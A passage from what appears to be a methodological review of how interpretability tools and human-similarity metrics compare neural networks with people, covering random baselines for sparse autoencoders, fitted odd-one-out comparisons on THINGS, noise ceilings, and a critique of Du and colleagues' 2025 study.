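The paper's headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every test. This doesn't refute the argument, because one random baseline with a similar score is enough to show that a high score on that test isn't proof of learned features. But an autoencoder that does well on all the tests is more impressive than the headline comparisons suggest.

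The score that guessing or doing nothing would get on each test also matters. In sparse probing, where chance is 50%, the random decoder kept 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance. The researchers suggest that some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. The causal editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall. The random decoder's 0.55 is barely above that, while the nearly random decoder's 0.73 is well above it and matches the trained autoencoder's score.

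In another layer of Gemma and in the language model Llama 3, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, and the random versions scored about the same. This is weak evidence against trained autoencoders because neither kind did much better than making no edit.

### How random the baselines are

A similar complication affects the interpretability scores, which were 0.87 for the nearly random decoder and 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini described each feature, then used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated it (half did). But the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and this baseline's encoder was fully trained. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The result therefore shows that features can be interpretable when their decoder directions are nearly random, not that random patterns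 of activity are just as interpretable.

The nearly random decoder could also learn a little during training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of aligning with an arbitrary true feature, but a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. When they repeated the experiment with a minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which reduces the second figure to about 0.31, sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This learning therefore explains little of the baseline's success.

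Across two autoencoder designs and three model layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the random versions in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. "Matching" is therefore too strong a word for many of the results. The trained versions are often better, but by much less than we should expect if these tests measured learned concepts.

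### Recovering features that the researchers planted

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature had a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 features. The researchers gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, then checked how many of the known features' directions had a close match in the decoder.

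When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

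An autoencoder can thus rebuild activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. This result is less damaging for TopK, the design that Heap and colleagues used. But on Gemma, the partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with the fully trained one, so its success in the artificial test may not carry over to real models. The artificial features also occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts such as "court" and "judge". On a separate benchmark with correlated features, though, TopK again did best.

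Rare features are the main concern when comparing models with people, because most human concepts appear in few texts. These experiments suggest that autoencoders are worst at finding rare features, so failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### What trained models add

The best reply to the critics is that better tests do separate trained models from random ones. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on a layer of Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. The trained model did only slightly better on interpretability, broadly in line with Heap and colleagues' findings, but clearly better on most tests that used human labels, especially sparse probing and a test of removing unwanted associations.

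In the association test, the researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier learns to rely partly on gender. They then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at telling professors from nurses when both groups include men and women. An autoencoder does well only if it represents gender separately from profession, which is much harder than having a feature for one word.

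The random model did better on one test, which measures whether switching off the features for one class harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with and the test measures changes in accuracy. The same objection applies to some extent to the association test, on which the trained model did better.

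Earlier studies also found differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues mention one where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be as rare in the data as many word meanings are. In another study, interpretability scores distinguished trained from random language models, but those models had only one layer.

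Karvonen and colleagues also report that probes reading concepts directly from the model's activations, without an autoencoder, were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random one. The trained model's corrected score is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88 when the baseline is random guessing at 50%, and (0.94 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.63 when the baseline is the random model.

Both numbers are useful. The first measures how much information about the concepts is in the trained model's activations, wherever it came from. The second measures how much of the possible improvement over a random network training achieved. The random network reaches 84% because texts about different professions contain different words and the network preserves many of those differences, not because of luck or an error in the method.

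The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. A trained model may use the word "papers" exactly as people do, even though an untrained model also has a feature for it. Subtracting the untrained score would then remove part of what the trained model shares with people. The subtraction is right for a claim that training gave the model a concept, but too strict for a claim that the model's activations distinguish the same things as people do.

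### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising the whole network is only one option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, which suit different claims:

- Randomising one block of layers shows whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- Using a partly trained version of the model shows whether the result appears early in training or only later.
- Shuffling the concept labels gives the ordinary permutation test, which shows whether the feature and the concept are related at all.
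- Rotating the activations at random shows whether single neurons matter. A rotation mixes the neurons but keeps all distances and angles between items, so it can't change a cosine-based odd-one-out choice or a CKA score.

None of these baselines can show that a feature matches the concept people have in mind. For example, training might produce a feature that is active on formal writing in general, which would beat every random baseline for "legal terminology" because legal texts are formal. To rule this out, researchers need texts that are formal or legal but not both, such as formal letters with no legal content and casual messages about a lawsuit.

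Computing time also affects the choice of baseline. Rotating activations or shuffling labels is quick, but a full baseline for a sparse autoencoder requires training a new autoencoder for each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per autoencoder on one high-end processor. At that rate, the 20 repeats needed for a p-value below 0.05 would take about 240 hours for a single layer of a fairly small model.

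## Does fitting a model to human data create the agreement?

A probe can find concepts even in an untrained network, partly because the probe learns from human labels. The same concern arises when researchers adjust a model's representations to fit human similarity judgements before measuring how well the two agree. The adjustment usually raises the score, and researchers disagree about what to infer about the model from the higher score.

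Supporters of fitting argue that a model may contain the features people use but weight them differently. For example, 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are dog breeds, so an ImageNet classifier has to use details of coat that hardly matter when a person compares a dog with a chair. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, liken reweighting to attention. Someone comparing only fruits attends to different features from someone comparing all kinds of objects. On this view, a score computed without reweighting understates what the model and people share.

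Critics reply that the adjustment comes from human answers, so the score describes the model and the human data combined. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a flexible fit can reveal relevant similarities between two systems but also hide important differences.

### How a fitted comparison works

Researchers use the representations as they are in a zero-shot comparison, but in a fitted comparison they first multiply each one by a matrix W learned from human choices. W can stretch or shrink features and mix them to make new ones.

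Suppose a model has two features, one for being an animal and one for being brown. It represents a brown dog as (1, 2), a grey wolf as (1, 0) and a brown sofa as (0, 2). The dot product is 1 for dog and wolf, 4 for dog and sofa, and 0 for wolf and sofa, so the model's odd one out is the wolf. If W doubles the animal feature and halves the brown one, the representations become (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product is now 4 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and sofa, and still 0 for wolf and sofa, so the odd one out is the sofa.

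To learn W, researchers turn the similarities into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. For items a, b and c,

p(c is the odd one out) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)],

where S_ab is the dot product of the transformed representations of a and b. In the example, W raises the probability of choosing the sofa from 0.05 to 0.94. A program then searches for the W that minimises

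−(average log probability of the human choices) + λ × penalty.

The penalty, known as regularisation, makes W less likely to fit quirks of the particular judgements. This matters because W can have more entries than there are judgements. For the image classifier VGG-19, the layer used has 4,096 features, so W has 16.8 million entries, nearly four for each of 4.5 million human judgements.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues penalised large entries, which pulls W towards zero and the predictions towards random guessing. Avitan and Golan penalised any departure from a matrix that scales all features equally, so a strong penalty returns the model to its zero-shot choices. Both groups chose the penalty strength, λ, by testing several values on judgements left out of the fit.

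The final test has to use new images as well as new triplets. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues assigned two thirds of the THINGS objects to fitting and one third to testing, and discarded every triplet that contained objects from both groups. This left about 433,000 of the 1.46 million triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

Peterson and colleagues showed why holding out whole images is worth the lost data. They fitted feature weights to people's similarity ratings for six sets of 120 images. For the best network, fitting raised the share of variance explained from 0.37 to 0.68 on average when the test pairs were new but their images were not. When the images were new too, the share was only 0.49, less than half of the apparent gain. When they shuffled the features and repeated the whole fit, it explained less than 1% of the variance, so the fit could not produce agreement on left-out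 pairs from features unrelated to the images.

### What the early studies found

In 2022, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared dozens of image models on the odd-one-out task. Size and architecture made almost no difference. Sixteen architectures trained in the same way had fitted scores between 55.0% and 56.1%, although their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 72% to 81%. The training objective, the quantity a network learns to optimise, mattered more. Changing it moved the fitted score of the ResNet-50 architecture by up to 7 points. Training data also mattered. Models trained on captioned images or on three billion labelled photographs reached about 60% to 61.5%.

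The W learned from THINGS also improved agreement with human data that was not used to fit it. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large CLIP model's correlation with human data on three other datasets rose from 0.36 to 0.73, from 0.36 to 0.64 and from 0.26 to 0.69.

This is good evidence that W captured something general about how people judge similarity. It is weaker evidence about the model, because W adds information from human data to every new test. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues point out that random THINGS triplets mostly test broad categories such as animals and food. A W that emphasises broad categories will probably help on any varied set of pictures.

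Fits to narrower data generalize poorly. When Peterson and colleagues fitted weights to animals and tested them on fruits, the weights explained 11% of the variance, while the network without any fit explained 27%. They report much better results from fitting five sets of images and predicting the sixth, but those results are hard to accept because fruits score 0.63 when the fit supposedly included no fruit, compared with 0.36 when it included other pictures of fruit.

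The gains may not extend to other kinds of behaviour either. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023), people learned from feedback which of two cartoon dinosaurs each picture should go to, or which of two pictures carried the higher reward. The researchers used 86 models to predict these choices. Representations already adjusted to fit human data did not predict the choices consistently better than the originals. One possible reason is that the researchers trained a small linear model on each representation to do the task, and this training may already do much of the reweighting.

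Demircan and colleagues also found that models predicted people's choices better when they were larger (correlation 0.48) or trained on more images (0.52). The 2022 finding about size may therefore apply to similarity judgements but not to how people learn new categories.

### How much a fit can change

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues measured how much of a model's original structure survives a fit to human choices. They found the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures in the CLIP model's representations. After an ordinary fit, only 12.2% of the pictures kept the same nearest neighbour. When the researchers added a term that penalises changes to local structure, 76.3% did. The two fitted versions agreed with people almost equally often, on 60.1% and 60.0% of triplets.

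The score on human choices therefore didn't show that the ordinary fit had disrupted the model's fine distinctions, but other tasks did. When the model had to learn new categories from five examples each, its average accuracy was 67.7% before fitting, 47.6% after the ordinary fit and 69.9% after the gentler one.

The gentler fit also gives supporters their best argument. It used judgements about only 1,854 images to reorganise a model trained on hundreds of millions, and it preserved most of the model's local structure. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues infer that CLIP already contained the concepts people use to organise objects. The same fit did not consistently help ImageNet classifiers on other tasks, and the researchers suspect that those networks lack some of these concepts.

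Fine-tuning changes the network's own weights and can raise agreement much further. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the image model ViT-L matched people on about 35% of a set of triplets, where guessing gives 33%. After fine-tuning towards human judgements, it matched them on 68.6%, more than the 61.9% on which people matched each other, and went from the worst model to the best. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that different models reach very similar scores after fine-tuning and an adjustment for context. A score measured after fine-tuning is therefore very weak evidence of how human-like the model was beforehand.

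### Testing whether the best fit finds the right model

Researchers often use fitted scores to decide which model is most like people. Avitan and Golan tested whether this works by creating data for which they knew the right answer. They started with 20 image models of various designs, all of which they fitted to 4.5 million THINGS judgements. Some of the scores, on images left out of the fit, were:

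| Model | Zero-shot | Features reweighted | Full W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| DINOv2-L | 41.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.5% |

About half of the average gain comes from reweighting, and only this half fits the supporters' idea that the features are the same but have different weights. The other half requires W to mix features into new ones. Fitting also brings the models' scores closer together. ViT-L/16 leads CLIP ResNet-50 by 5.9 points before fitting and trails it by 0.3 afterwards.

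The test then had four steps:

1. Take one fitted model as the true source. Adjust how random its choices are until they vary as much as human answers do, using a human ceiling of 67.8%.
2. Draw synthetic answers from it for new triplets.
3. Fit all 20 models to these answers from scratch, including the source.
4. Check whether the source predicts held-out answers best.

Avitan and Golan repeated this 30 times with each model as the source, for a total of 600 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets. Picking a winner at random would be right 5% of the time.

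With a few thousand triplets, the method found the true source less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of a small experiment, it did so less than half the time. Accuracy levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million triplets. When they added ten more models, accuracy levelled off at about 70%.

Some of these mistakes confused models of different types, which makes them more serious. In the simulations with 30 models, the winner had the same type of training objective as the source only 73.7% of the time, although there were just three types. It had the same type of architecture 70.3% of the time, and there were only two types. Some models were also more likely than others to win by mistake. CLIP ResNet-50 often won when another model had produced the answers, so a win for it on real human data would be weak evidence that people resemble it.

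Earlier tests gave more encouraging results, but under easier conditions. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) used the activations of known networks in place of brain recordings, without the noise of real data, and linear regression identified most of the networks. It also found that AlexNet predicted real brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), CKA matched corresponding layers of retrained networks, but linear regression did not. Avitan and Golan note that the regression had no held-out test, so overfitting could explain its failure.

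### Why the wrong model wins

One possible cause of misidentification was the size of W, since models with more features have more numbers to adjust. Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 features, but accuracy did not improve. They then looked for model properties associated with misidentification and found two.

One is how far the fit moves a model's similarity structure, measured as 1 minus the correlation between its dissimilarity matrices before and after fitting. This shift was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. The other is the effective dimension of the fitted representation, which was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet B7. The method often failed to identify Inception-ResNet-v2 and EfficientNet B7 as the sources of their own data.

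A plausible explanation is that a source with a large shift or many dimensions needs a complicated W, which has to be relearned from noisy answers. Another source that starts closer to the human structure needs a simpler W and can overtake it. The evidence is stronger for the shift than for dimensionality. With a different measure of dimensionality, the effect of the shift was still significant, but the effect of dimensionality was not.

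Restricting W made the true source easier to identify but lowered the models' accuracy on human choices. Avitan and Golan therefore advise against choosing a method by predictive accuracy alone. They recommend three changes:

- Test models on images unlike those used for fitting, or on images chosen to make the models disagree.
- Restrict the fit, for example by ruling out negative values in the transformed representations so that features can't cancel each other, or by allowing only as much adjustment as the differences between individual people justify.
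- Build better assumptions into the models themselves, so that they need less adjustment afterwards.

The simulations cover only one task and one set of models, and the success rate would differ with other tasks or models. They were also easier than a real comparison, because the true source was always among the candidates. In a real comparison the source is the human mind, and no candidate is an exact copy of it.

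### What a fitted score can answer

A high fitted score on new images shows that the model's activations contain enough linearly extractable information to predict many human choices. This is enough for predicting human judgements or building an image search that suits people. It doesn't show that the model itself organises objects as people do, because the agreement may come from W, which was fitted to human data. The zero-shot score tests this more directly, although it can miss concepts that the model has but weights differently from people.

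Testing on held-out items is the minimum control, and the number of items matters more than the number of pairs. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to reweight image features to match brain recordings for 55 street scenes. The scenes form 1,485 pairs, but weights fitted on half of the scenes did not generalize to the other half, and the researchers considered the attempt unsuccessful.

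As with probes, researchers need to repeat the same fit on an untrained network. The 2022 comparison and Avitan and Golan's study used only trained networks, so neither shows how much of a fitted score of 55% or 60% depends on training. For example, a score of 60% is 27 points above guessing. If an untrained network reached 45% after the same fit, 15 of those points would be due to training.

Another useful check is to fit the model to wrong answers. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues replaced each human choice with a different object and repeated their gentler fit. The representations either stayed the same or became much worse for other tasks, so the earlier improvement on those tasks probably came from the human information rather than the fitting procedure.

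To claim that one model is more human-like than another, researchers also need to run a recovery simulation with their own models and amount of data. If the method can't tell the two models apart when one of them produced the answers, its result on human answers is weak evidence that either model is more human-like.

Finally, publishing scores from before and after fitting shows readers how much of the agreement depends on the fit. In the 2022 comparison, VGG-13 matched 52.2% of human choices before fitting and CLIP ViT-L/14 matched 46.7%. After fitting, VGG-13 matched 55.8% and CLIP matched 60.6%. VGG-13's original similarities were closer to people's, but CLIP contained more of the information needed to predict human choices.

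## How human disagreement sets the top of the scale

After fitting, CLIP ViT-L/14 matched 60.6% of human choices on the odd-one-out task. Because people disagree, no model could have matched more than about 67%. To judge how close a model is to people, researchers need both ends of the scale:

share of the human level = (s − c) / (h − c),

where s is the model's score, c the chance baseline and h the human ceiling. If guessing is the baseline, CLIP has covered about 80% of the distance. Researchers disagree about h as well as c, because there are several ways to measure how well people agree.

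### Whose agreement sets the ceiling

Suppose that 70% of people pick the first object in a triplet, 20% the second and 10% the third. Three measures of human agreement then give very different results:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 54% |
| One person with the most popular answer | 70% |
| The majority of 15 people with the majority of 15 others | about 97% |

Suppose 70% of people pick one object, 20% pick a second and 10% pick a third. Two people chosen at random then pick the same object with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. This is a natural standard for judging whether a model could pass for another person. A model can exceed it by always giving the most popular answer, which matches 70% of people. So a model can predict people's choices better than the average person does without having better concepts.

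Real data show the same difference. On Reznik and colleagues' controversial images, two people agreed 81% of the time, while one person matched the majority of the other nine 85% to 87% of the time.

The argument for using the majority as the target is that it removes most individual slips and quirks. The ceiling then depends on group size. In the example, it rises from 54% with one person on each side to 97% with 15, and approaches 100% as the groups grow.

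Dividing a score by a ceiling is valid only when both use the same target. In the example, the model that always gives the most popular answer matches individuals 70% of the time and the majority of 15 people about 99% of the time. Dividing 70% by the majority's ceiling of 97% makes this ideal model appear to reach only 72% of the human level. Dividing 99% by the individual ceiling of 70% puts it at 141%.

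### The THINGS ceilings

Hebart and colleagues had many people judge each triplet in three sets of 1,000. The share of people who gave the most common answer to a triplet averaged 68.91%, 68.74% and 67.67% in the three sets. They note that this method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because which answer is most common depends partly on chance. If 30 people guessed at random among the three answers, the most common answer would get about 42% of the votes on average, although nobody can predict a random guess more than a third of the time.

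Avitan and Golan's estimate of 67.8% avoids this problem because it leaves each person out of the majority they are compared with. It is close to the 67.22% that Muttenthaler and colleagues used, so the ceiling for predicting one person's choice is fairly secure.

Hebart and colleagues also showed one set of triplets twice to the same people, who repeated their own choice 86.34% of the time. Memory may have raised this figure, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, or about a minute at the typical speed. Even so, the gap between 86% and 68% suggests that much of the disagreement in THINGS comes from lasting differences between people. If everyone chose at random with the same odds, people would match their own earlier choices no more often than they match a stranger's. A model fitted to one person might therefore do better than 68%.

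Athreya and Malladi confuse these ceilings. They score models against the most common human choice and express some scores as fractions of 0.863, which they describe as the rate at which the most common choice repeats. According to Hebart and colleagues, 0.863 is the rate at which individuals repeat their own choices.

GPT-5's score of 0.531 is 62% of a ceiling of 0.863 but 78% of a ceiling of 0.678. The lower ceiling is appropriate if the target is a single person's answer, which is all that THINGS has for most triplets. If the target is the majority's choice, neither ceiling is right, and the correct one should come from comparing the majorities of two separate groups. Using the wrong ceiling doesn't change the ranking of the models, because every score is divided by the same number, so it affects only claims about how close they are to people.

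### Human agreement on the 400 images

The choice between raw agreement and kappa matters at the top of the scale too. In the earlier example of 400 images, the model matched people's majority label on 78%, with a kappa of 0.24. Suppose that a typical person matches the majority of the others on 88%, and that both the person and the majority say "animal" on 80%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the human kappa is

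(0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625.

The model reaches 89% of the human level by raw agreement (0.78/0.88) and 39% by kappa (0.241/0.625). The program that labels every image "animal" reaches 91% by raw agreement and 0% by kappa.

The difference comes from the 80 images that the majority calls "not animal". The typical person matches the majority on 56 of them and the model on only 26.

The 39% is also imprecise. Even if we knew the human kappa exactly, the confidence interval for the model's kappa would run from 21% to 58% of the human level.

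### Lower and upper noise ceilings in RSA

In representational similarity analysis, researchers often correlate the model's dissimilarity matrix with each person's matrix and average the results. People's matrices differ, so even a perfect model of what they share can't reach an average correlation of 1. Researchers therefore usually calculate two ceilings for this average.

For the upper ceiling, researchers correlate each person's matrix with the average matrix of the whole group, including that person. If the researchers first put everyone's distances on the same scale, no single matrix can match these people better on average. But the group average also contains each person's own quirks, so this ceiling is too high for a model that captures only what people share. For the lower ceiling, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. This ceiling is usually too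 low, because the average of a few other people is a noisy estimate of what everyone shares.

A simple model shows how the number of people affects the two ceilings. Suppose each person's matrix combines a shared structure with unrelated individual noise, and any two people's matrices correlate at r. With N people,

lower ceiling = r√(N − 1) / √(1 + (N − 2)r),

upper ceiling = √((1 + (N − 1)r) / N).

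A perfect model of the shared structure would score √r. If r is 0.25, the perfect model scores 0.50 and the ceilings are:

| Number of people | Lower ceiling | Upper ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

With eight people, a model that scores 0.21 reaches 50% of the lower ceiling and 36% of the upper one. The correct figure is 42%, so reporting only the lower ceiling makes the model look better than it is.

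These ceilings apply only when researchers compare the model with each person separately. Ogg and colleagues instead compared language models with the average ratings of eight people. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual ratings, so with the same r of 0.25, a perfect model would correlate at 0.85 with the group average.

### How accurate the estimates are

Noise ceilings are also common in studies that use a model's activations to predict brain recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, tested five ways of estimating them on simulated recordings with a known ceiling and looked for the same patterns in real recordings. They also derived formulas for four of the methods. The existing methods underestimated the true ceiling in different settings.

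Two of the methods correlate one recording with an average of the recordings, much as in RSA. One includes that recording in the average and the other leaves it out. When the recordings are repeats from one person under constant conditions, one estimate normally approaches the true ceiling from above and the other from below. When the recordings come from different people, both estimates settle below the true ceiling, even with a very large group.

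Ceilings estimated from the group average can be too low because researchers usually fit the model to each person's brain separately, which lets it adapt to individual differences that the group average can't capture. As more people are included, the estimates approach the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine similarity between the person's response pattern and the group's. If the true ceiling is 0.60 and the cosine similarity is 0.80, they approach 0.48. A model that scores 0.45 then appears to reach 94% of the ceiling, although it reaches only 75%. In simulations of different people watching a television episode, the estimate meant as an upper limit fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight people.

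Maier and colleagues note that RSA avoids this bias when it uses the same prediction for everyone. The bias could return if researchers reweight a model's features for each person before comparing similarity structures. The group's ceiling would then no longer limit the fitted model.

Another method fits a linear model to predict one person's recordings from everyone else's, then extrapolates to an infinite number of people. The resulting ceiling was also too low in the simulations, which may explain why published models often score above their supposed ceiling.

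Some errors are simpler. Researchers can split the recordings into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. If that correlation is ρ, the ceiling for a model's correlation with the full average is

√(2ρ / (1 + ρ)).

The fraction corrects for each half having fewer recordings than the whole. The square root is necessary because both halves contain noise and the model's predictions don't, but Maier and colleagues report that researchers often leave it out. If ρ is 0.60, the ceiling is 0.87 with the square root and 0.75 without it. Omitting it therefore raises a model that scores 0.60 from 69% of the ceiling to 80%.

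When only a lower limit for the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by the lower limit, capped at 1. In the example with a score of 0.45 and an estimated ceiling of 0.48, the range is 0.45 to 0.94. This is less satisfying than a single percentage, but it includes the correct answer of 0.75.

Their evidence that the estimates are too low comes from mathematics and simulations, because nobody knows the true ceiling of a real brain recording. The real data followed the predicted patterns, but many different true ceilings could have produced them.

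### When context looks like disagreement

The ceiling also depends on what information a model has about the context. Suppose people pick the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. If they have just seen a deer, they may pick the canoe, because the cart's horse makes them think of animals. If they have just seen a boat, they may pick the dog. If both contexts are equally common and everyone answers this way, a model that ignores the context can match at most half of the answers, while one that uses it could match them all.

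*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tests this idea on data from an earlier experiment. People saw one image in the middle of a grid and picked the two most similar of the eight around it. The researchers combined the two picks with one of the six remaining images to make a triplet, and treated the unpicked image as the odd one out and the central image as the context. They trained a small network to turn the context image into a matrix A, which changes how the model compares images i and j:

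similarity = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are their representations.

For a version of DINOv2 already fine-tuned on human judgements, accuracy was 59.8% with a transformation that had no context and 68.7% when context was added. The paper's headline improvement of up to 15% is relative, and equals 8.9 percentage points here. Across six models, context added between 6.7 and 10.0 points in the table of results and between 7.9 and 9.2 in a separate bootstrap analysis.

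The way the researchers built the triplets probably helped. People compared each image only with the central one, so the "odd one out" was an image they hadn't picked as similar to it. A model that knows the central image could find the answer by choosing the image least like it, without learning how context changes the relations among the other three. The researchers also held out trials rather than images, so many test images may have appeared in training. The study shows that context helps predict these choices, but the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary odd-one-out judgements.

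Estimating the ceiling was difficult because only one person saw each trial. The researchers therefore treated trials as repeats if their images belonged to the same ImageNet classes, even if the photographs differed. For each group of repeats, they took the share of the most common answer, then averaged these shares.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. People may disagree because of differences that a model can detect, such as whether a horse is visible in a photograph of a cart, which makes the ceiling too low. Having few answers in a group makes it too high. With only two answers per group, for example, the most common answer would have an average share of 67% even if people guessed at random, because its share is always at least half.

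### Does dividing by the ceiling inflate the score?

Critics object that dividing a model's score by a human ceiling rewards poor human data. If people answer carelessly, they agree less with each other, and a model needs less agreement to reach the "human level". Hebart and colleagues discarded about 15% of their judgements because participants answered too quickly or too repetitively, or gave inconsistent ages.

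Careless answers can inflate a model's share of the human level, depending on which ceiling researchers use. Suppose that 20% of answers in an odd-one-out study are random clicks. A model's score against individual answers moves 20% closer to chance. The ceiling for predicting individuals from a large majority does too, so the model's share stays the same. But the agreement between two people moves 36% closer to chance, because either of them may have clicked at random. If researchers use this pairwise agreement as the ceiling, the model's share rises by a quarter.

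This favours using the majority-based ceiling when models are scored against individuals, as long as enough people judge each item. The scores and the ceiling also need to come from similar people and items. Researchers should publish both the score and the ceiling with confidence intervals, so readers can see whether a high percentage comes from a good model or a low ceiling.

A deeper objection is that the group's answers may not describe any real person. Suppose three people judge three triplets, and each person disagrees with the other two on a different triplet. The majority's three answers, taken together, then match nobody's. Averages of similarity ratings have the same problem. If half of a group considers whales very similar to fish and the other half considers them very different, the average falls in between, at a rating nobody gave.

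A single ceiling can also hide large individual differences, as the error-consistency ceiling of 0.489 for silhouettes does. Modelling each person separately would avoid the averaging, but it needs far more data than the average of about 380 judgements that each person gave in THINGS.

High agreement among the THINGS raters also can't show that people in other cultures would organise the objects in the same way. The objects come from American English, and Hebart and colleagues recruited the raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

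Pooling people from different cultures doesn't solve this. Suppose two equally large populations agree 80% of the time internally and 60% of the time with each other. Two people drawn from the pooled group agree 70% of the time. A model that behaves exactly like a member of one population also agrees with the pooled group 70% of the time, so it would appear to reach the human level. Researchers would notice its bias only if they reported its agreement with each population separately.

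## Testing a published claim of human-like concepts

The 2025 study by Du and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is a useful test case because its claim is prominent and its data are public. Its title says that human-like object concepts "emerge naturally" in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The Chinese Academy of Sciences told the public that such models develop these concepts "spontaneously". There seems to be no direct published reply to the study, but several later papers are relevant to it, including one from the same group.

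### How the study worked

The two main models were GPT-3.5, which handles only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. Both judged the same 4.7 million odd-one-out triplets that people had judged for THINGS. Gemini saw three photographs side by side, while GPT-3.5 read the objects' names and short definitions from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia. Both prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, so neither model could reason in writing before choosing.

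The researchers then fitted a list of numbers to each object, using the method that had produced the 66 human dimensions. Starting from 100 random numbers per object, a program minimised

−(sum of the log probabilities of the model's choices) + λ × (sum of all the numbers),

with no negative numbers allowed. The penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero, which leaves each object with a few properties. The researchers kept 66 dimensions per model to match the human set, so the equal count isn't evidence of similarity.

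For each dimension, ten of the authors looked at 12 of its top images and wrote labels of one or two words, and the lead authors then chose a final name. They judged 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones easy to interpret. They also asked a newer Gemini model to name the dimensions of both models. The paper's table marks that model's labels as inconsistent with the authors' for 12 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 24 of Gemini's. Some of these verdicts are strict, such as the one on "beach vacation" for a dimension the authors had called summer-related. Others suggest real ambiguity, as when the model chose "obsolete technology" for a dimension the authors saw as roundness.

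### Floor, null and ceiling

The paper's most prominent percentages don't measure agreement with people. They show how well each system's 66 dimensions predict that system's own choices on new triplets:

| System | Own choices predicted | Own ceiling | Reported share of ceiling | Share of the way from guessing to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87.1% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 85.9% | 74% |
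| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95.4% | 91% |

The guessing floor of 33.3% is right for this test because each object has the same 66 numbers wherever it appears in the triplet, so the fit can't use a model's bias toward one position. But the reported shares of the ceiling don't account for this floor. Random guessing would reach 45% of Gemini's ceiling, so the last column gives lower figures.

Each system also has its own ceiling. For the two models, the researchers repeated 1,000 triplets between 14 and 25 times and measured how consistent the answers were. GPT-3.5's consistency of only 65% is surprising because the researchers had set the models' randomness almost to zero, and the methods section doesn't explain it. If the order of the objects changed between repeats, position preferences could account for some of the inconsistency.

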